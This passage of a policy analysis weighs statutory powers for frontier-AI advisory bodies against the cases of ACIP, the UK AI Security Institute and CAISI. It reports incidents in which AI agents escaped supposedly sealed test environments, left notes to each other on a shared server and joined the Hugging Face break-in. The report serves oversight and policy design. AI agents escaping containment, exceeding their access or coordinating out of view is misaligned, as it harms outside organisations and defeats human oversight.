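The Office of Technology Assessment's equal division between the parties was a good safeguard against partisan control, but it did not protect the budget. A legislature that funds its own adviser can abolish it in practice by leaving its funding out of a spending bill. The reactor safety committee has been safer from this, partly because companies need licences and the committee's advice is a required step in licensing. No congressional procedure depended on a report from the office.

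### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) had the kind of legal role the technology office lacked. It has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, since 1964. Once the CDC director adopts one of its recommendations, most private insurers must eventually cover the vaccine at no charge. Laws on Medicaid and veterans' health care also refer to its recommendations. The committee also decides which vaccines a federal programme buys for children whose families might not be able to afford them.

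On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the federal vaccine panel. He had the power to appoint members, and no law required him to show cause before removing them. He called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). He began naming replacements two days after the dismissals. Over the following six months the new members voted to stop recommending flu vaccines that contain the preservative thimerosal. They also ended the general recommendations for COVID-19 vaccination and for vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B when the mother tests negative, leaving both to individual decisions.

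The government then bypassed even the new committee. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from seventeen to eleven, after President Trump ordered a comparison with other rich countries. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups, which had been suing since July 2025, challenged both this change and the new appointments.

The government argued that the committee was purely advisory and that the secretary's general power to advise the states let him change the vaccine schedule alone. When Judge Brian Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, the government's lawyer said it could not. Murphy rejected the government's position in his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on 16 March. He reasoned that Congress would have had no reason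 to name the committee in so many laws if the CDC could act without it, and that the agency had to at least consider the committee's recommendations before adopting a schedule.

He also found that the new committee probably failed to meet the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement for balance. Even on a generous reading, only six of its fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended the January schedule, thirteen of the appointments and the new committee's votes. The order was preliminary and did not reinstate the dismissed members. Murphy declined to choose a lawful committee because balancing the membership was the agency's job.

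The ruling restored the old recommendations but left no working committee to make new ones. In April 2026, the government appealed only the suspension of the appointments. In its *Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), it complained that Murphy had left the committee without a quorum instead of suspending only as many members as he needed to correct the imbalance. At a hearing in October, the chief judge of the appeals court, David Barron, said the order did not explain why the law allowed or justified blocking the appointees (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). By then the committee had not met since the ruling.

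The two sides disagree about who is responsible for the delay. The government's lawyer said that a court might also block any new appointments. Experts quoted in UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* say nothing stops Kennedy from appointing qualified members through the proper procedure. The order supports them, since Murphy expressly left the government free to assemble a lawful committee. The health department is accepting nominations until 31 December 2026. It also issued a new charter in June that narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The Infectious Diseases Society of America, which publishes IDSA Reporter, is one of the plaintiffs.

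In August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. The committee has not recommended it, so private insurers do not have to cover it, and some patients have paid for it themselves, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. Insurers get notice before a recommendation binds them, so one made after the end of 2026 would not oblige them to cover the vaccine until at least January 2029. Medicare covers it because Congress wrote flu vaccines into the programme directly. Insurers have promised to keep paying until the end of 2027 for vaccines the committee had already recommended. Medical societies now publish their own recommendations, but these do not legally oblige insurers to cover a vaccine.

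The legal weight of ACIP's advice helped protect the committee by giving the judge a reason to overturn a schedule made without it. But it also made control of the membership more valuable and allowed an empty committee to hold up coverage for millions of people. EPA's air pollution committee, like ACIP, could be dismissed, but its empty seats did not delay anyone's medical care.

In *Congress Must Protect the CDC From Politics*, Romanik proposes that Congress write the committee into law, set qualifications for its members, and allow the secretary to remove them only for cause. The secretary would also have to explain publicly any departure from the committee's advice. Those rules would have made the June 2025 dismissals much harder to defend in court. They would do less to prevent vacancies, because the secretary could still leave seats empty as members' terms expire. Congress would also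 need to set a deadline for filling seats or let members serve until they are replaced.

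## Whether a body advising on frontier AI needs statutory authority

A legislature can give an adviser on frontier AI some powers and withhold others. Several laws named the US vaccine committee, for example, yet the health secretary could still dismiss all its members. The need for statutory authority should therefore be considered separately for each of five powers: a secure existence and budget, access to unreleased models and incident data, freedom to publish, a duty on the government to respond, and the power to start a regulator's procedure. The value of these powers depends partly on the fact that AI companies hold most of the evidence and release new models quickly. Anthropic launched two in September 2026, three weeks apart, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

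### What each power would do

A body that cannot easily be abolished is better protected when its findings annoy the government. The US testing centre, CAISI, lacks that protection. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross was among the officials who had told the centre to stop publishing in June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

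A law that fixed the centre's duties and its place in government would make such a move harder, much as the 1957 law protected the reactor safety committee's basic functions. It would not guarantee funding, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment showed. It would protect staff and members only if it gave them fixed terms and barred dismissal without cause.

Access to evidence matters more for AI than it did for most older technologies. EPA's air pollution advisers could read published studies, and the reactor committee could examine plans that companies had to submit for a licence. Outsiders cannot study an unreleased AI model, or a company's records of how one misbehaved, unless the company agrees. The company may not know what its records contain. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found that Claude models had broken into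 three organisations from supposedly sealed test environments, in one case as early as April (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*).

Britain's voluntary reporting scheme for nanotechnology received 13 submissions, which shows that a government may learn little when reporting is optional. A legal right of access also needs careful wording. Congress had to amend the statute of the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to confirm the board's access.

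Freedom to publish allows other companies, legislators and the public to act on a finding that officials would rather keep private. The reactor committee's duty to publish did not cover its unsent 1966 letter on melting cores, because the letter was a general warning. An AI body would need the right to publish general warnings as well as reports on particular models, except for details that would help an attacker. It would also need a limit on how long ministers could hold a report for review, because an assessment is much less useful once the company has replaced the model.

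A duty to respond helps when officials would otherwise do nothing about a warning. The twelve-month deadline that EPA had under the Toxic Substances Control Act would be too long for AI, because a company may release several new models in that time. The energy secretary's 45-day deadline for answering the defence nuclear board would suit AI better. But a duty to respond cannot make a government spend money, as the British academies found with their nanotechnology report.

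The power to start a regulator's procedure is useful to an advisory body when the regulator would prefer to wait. The EU's scientific panel can do this by issuing a qualified alert. But Britain and the United States have no regulator dedicated to frontier AI. They would have to create one, or give the job to an existing agency, before an adviser could start a procedure.

### The UK AI Security Institute

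Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a body can do valuable work with none of these powers. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the House of Commons, describes it as the first state-backed organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. The institute tests new models before and after release under voluntary agreements, but cannot order a company to do anything.

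The institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, many of whom took a pay cut to join from AI companies, according to a September 2026 column in Mint. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the October budget added £120 million. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American centre's annual funding at about an eighth of the institute's. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one because it counts a government loan to the American centre as well as its $10 million from Congress.

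Until September 2026 the institute had unusually good access to frontier models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*). In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to see both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

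Ministers also say that the institute has found a large number of vulnerabilities that companies then fixed before release (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The companies' own documents are better evidence. According to Transformer, those that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The centre may still have found some, but its findings may have stayed secret. In a May 2026 press release, CAISI, as it was then called, counted more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them of unreleased models.

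The institute also has unusually close links to decision-makers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. In late November 2026 the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*).

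No law required Burnham to respond, so this is an impressive result for an adviser without powers. But a cyberattack using AI tools had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and a commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to prompt him to act. The public could read the letter because Burnham asked the institute to publish it, which a prime minister who disliked its contents might not have done.

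Companies probably cooperate because they get expert testing at public expense and a government's involvement makes their safety claims more believable. Their interest in the institute seems genuine. The trade association techUK had lobbied for the extra money, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

### Six weeks without early access

The arrangement had already shown signs of weakness in 2024, when MPs were worried by reports that some developers had not given the institute the access they had promised at Bletchley Park, as Computer Weekly noted. The more serious interruption began on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

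Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. A senior American official defended it by saying "they're American companies". British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, and OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

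The Trump administration reversed its position on 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks with the Americans and a summit hosted by King Charles. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

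The episode shows that voluntary access can disappear even when a company is willing to grant it, but it is weaker evidence that a British statute would have helped. Making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would have given the companies a reason to argue with the White House, but they might instead have launched in Britain later, or not at all. An American law giving CAISI a right of access would be much easier to enforce, since most of the developers are in the United States.

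### A promise of statutory footing

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. In office it went further, telling a Commons committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to Radmore in *Government responds on governance of AI*. A minister still spoke of frontier AI legislation in March 2025 (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). That July an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the same minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). The government gave the House of Lords much the same answer in October 2025.

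According to Rough, the government had still not introduced the promised law by October 2026. An act passed that year lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used this power. When Narayan set out new plans on 12 October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

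At about the same time, the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That would fill the largest gap in the institute's position, but it would not settle how Britain could enforce an inspection in California. The clause was not yet law on 18 November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards.

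The committee of MPs wants a regulator separate from the institute. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The campaign group ControlAI would instead make the institute the regulator. The Mint columnist also favours this because it would shorten the route from testing to enforcement.

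The committee's design looks better for an institute that relies on companies' trust, because the institute would not decide on penalties. The design also lets elected ministers decide how much risk is acceptable, as the Academy's committee on Yucca Mountain thought proper. Its drawback is that the regulator would need its own experts, or it would depend on the institute to tell it when to act.

### Objections to writing powers into law

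Opponents of a statute worry that companies would share less with a body that could compel them to disclose information. Developers often give the American centre models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and de Zoete says his institute talks to companies every day. A company facing an inspector might hand over only what the law required and have lawyers check every answer. This risk is greatest when the same body also imposes penalties. The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence but cannot punish anyone, and most recipients of its recommendations follow them. A legislature could set a minimum that AI companies must disclose and leave them free to share more.

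Legal powers also give politicians and companies more reason to capture a body. The vaccine committee's role in insurance coverage was one reason to want control of its membership. But lacking a statute does not prevent political interference. CAISI has none, and the White House removed its director after four days. Rules on appointment and dismissal matter more to a body's independence than whether it has legal powers. British ministers, for example, cannot remove members of the Climate Change Committee at will.

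Capture by industry is also a risk. The British institute recruits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a House of Lords committee wanted stronger governance and transparency there to guard against capture, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A statute could require staff to declare their interests and make the institute answer to Parliament. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request.

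Legal definitions may go out of date, as California's computing threshold could. A British private member's bill to ban superintelligence uses no numerical threshold. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. That wording should last, but a developer could hardly know before building a system whether the ban applied to it.

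Testing methods are also unsettled. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A legislature can avoid writing immature methods into law by putting the body's powers in the statute and leaving technical details to regulations. However, those regulations may not get written, as the British government's unused powers show.

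Statutory procedures can be slow. EPA took years to replace its rejected particle limit, whereas NIH, working without a statute, amended its recombinant DNA guidelines every few months. Most of EPA's delay came from making and defending a binding rule. An adviser does not need to make a binding rule to inspect a model or publish a warning, so it could have those powers without becoming as slow as a regulator.

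Compulsory testing might also entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford it. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and* makes this point about OpenAI, which has called for mandatory safety requirements and independent assessments. OpenAI wants the rules to apply only to the largest developers, which would spare smaller rivals the cost. Funding the tests publicly, as Britain does, would further reduce the largest companies' advantage.

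### The proposals and who backs them

The main American bills would strengthen CAISSI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its current role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. A longer draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to employ a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The superintelligence ban proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

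Several British proposals focus on enforcement. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants an independent body that can issue codes of practice and impose sanctions (ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). An amendment to the cyber bill would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that threatened a catastrophe, and operators could challenge the decision in the High Court (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has proposed emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies and direct their actions in a crisis, according to Burges Salmon.

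On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The body would also keep a registry of serious incidents, which the scientists said governments should eventually make public. They also called on developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first and accept independent oversight (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026)). A shared registry would help with incidents that cross borders, but governments would still have to require their companies to report. The United States, where most of the developers are, voted against even the UN's advisory panel.

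| Proposal | Backers | Main powers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (US) | Members of the House Science Committee | Secure existence and more money for CAISSI | The committee considered it in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (US) | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Budget, and licensing of auditors | A draft, not introduced by July 2026 |
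| Superintelligence ban (US) | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | A new department, a pause and a ban | Introduced in September 2026, not law |
| New clause in the cyber bill (UK) | The government | Inspection and testing of AI companies | Proposed in October 2026, when the bill was in the Lords |
| AI Safety and Security Bill (UK) | Commons business committee | Access, incident reports and a regulator that can stop releases | Recommended in November 2026 for the next session |
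| AI oversight body (UK) | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Codes of practice and sanctions | Recommended in September 2026 |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Alex Sobel MP and ControlAI | A ban, and monitoring of the resources needed to build superintelligence | Private member's bill, introduced in September 2026 |
| Emergency shutdown amendment (UK) | Sobel, ControlAI and 11 supporting MPs | Closing data centres and AI systems | Without government endorsement in May 2026 |
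| International body | About 400 scientists | Containment standards and an incident registry | An open letter |

Compulsory incident reporting has the widest support. OpenAI has said it wants to report incidents to the federal government, and President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, though no federal statute requires them to. British ministers are also considering a reporting duty, but Polo pointed out that it might apply only to the operators of essential services that AI systems attack, not to the AI companies.

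Some prominent people think new powers are unnecessary. Virkkunen, of the European Commission, told Reuters in October that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. The Act already gives an expert panel some statutory powers, so her claim is not an argument against such powers. It depends on the Act covering models that escape during testing, which no court has confirmed.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as signs that AI threatens human survival. He may be right, but aviation and nuclear power have incident reporting because engineering fails, so the case for a reporting law does not depend on whether AI could wipe out humanity.

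British ministers have argued that existing regulators know their own sectors best. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, agrees that relying on them lets regulation adapt well to different uses of AI, but says many of them lack money, powers and technical expertise. Regulating AI at the point of use also misses cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was still testing.

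President Trump prefers self-policing by companies. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Company testing is indispensable, since no government could repeat all of it. But a company cannot disclose an incident it has not noticed, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until days after Hugging Face had detected and contained it.

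### The Hugging Face break-in under each power

The July 2026 break-in is a concrete test case for these powers. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed that agents were leaving notes on a shared server and that one had reached the internet. The table covers a hypothetical American advisory body with one of the powers at a time.

| Power | What the body could have done | What would still have needed a regulator |
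|---|---|---|
| Secure existence and budget | Kept a trained team ready to investigate, even if its last report had angered the White House | Any order to OpenAI |
| Access to unreleased models | Tested whether the models cheated or tried to escape | Making OpenAI change or delay its evaluations |
| Access to incident data | Learned of the notes in late May, if the law covered near misses | Making OpenAI close the shared server |
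| Freedom to publish | Warned other developers to check their own test environments | Making them do so |
| Duty on the government to respond | Obtained a public answer by a fixed date | Choosing a remedy and enforcing it |
| Power to start a procedure | Forced a decision on whether to investigate | Carrying out the investigation and penalising any breach |

Access to the models would have been of limited help. The British institute had tested GPT-5.6 before the break-in and found vulnerabilities in it, and GPT-5.6 Sol still took part in the attack. Such tests show what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The body would have had to inspect OpenAI's testing arrangements to learn whether the company had left a server open or whether its staff understood the messages they found there.

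Incident data would have been more valuable, but only if "incident" was defined broadly. In late May no one outside OpenAI was yet known to have been harmed, so a duty to report serious damage would not have applied. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, the body could have been alerted roughly six weeks before the attack, provided that the OpenAI team recognised what it had seen. The power to demand documents would also have been useful after the attack, because the outside investigators had to work within the scope that OpenAI set.

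Who has to report also matters. Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion without knowing where it came from, while OpenAI had the records that could explain it. If only victims had been required to report, the body would have received Hugging Face's account but not OpenAI's records. If both companies had reported to the same place, investigators might have linked the two accounts before OpenAI did so on 20 July.

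If the body had received the near-miss report and sent the government a public warning on 1 June, Anthropic might have searched its own records that month rather than after OpenAI's disclosure in late July. The warning could have described the weakness in general terms without saying how to exploit it. A 45-day response deadline like the energy secretary's would have given the government until 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The two weeks the EU allows for a qualified alert would have ended on 15 June, 25 days before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials.

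Even then, the government could have met its deadline by explaining why it planned to do nothing. An adviser with all five powers could not have made OpenAI disconnect the shared server or pause its evaluations. That would have taken a regulator with authority over models still in testing, and the United States had no such regulator.
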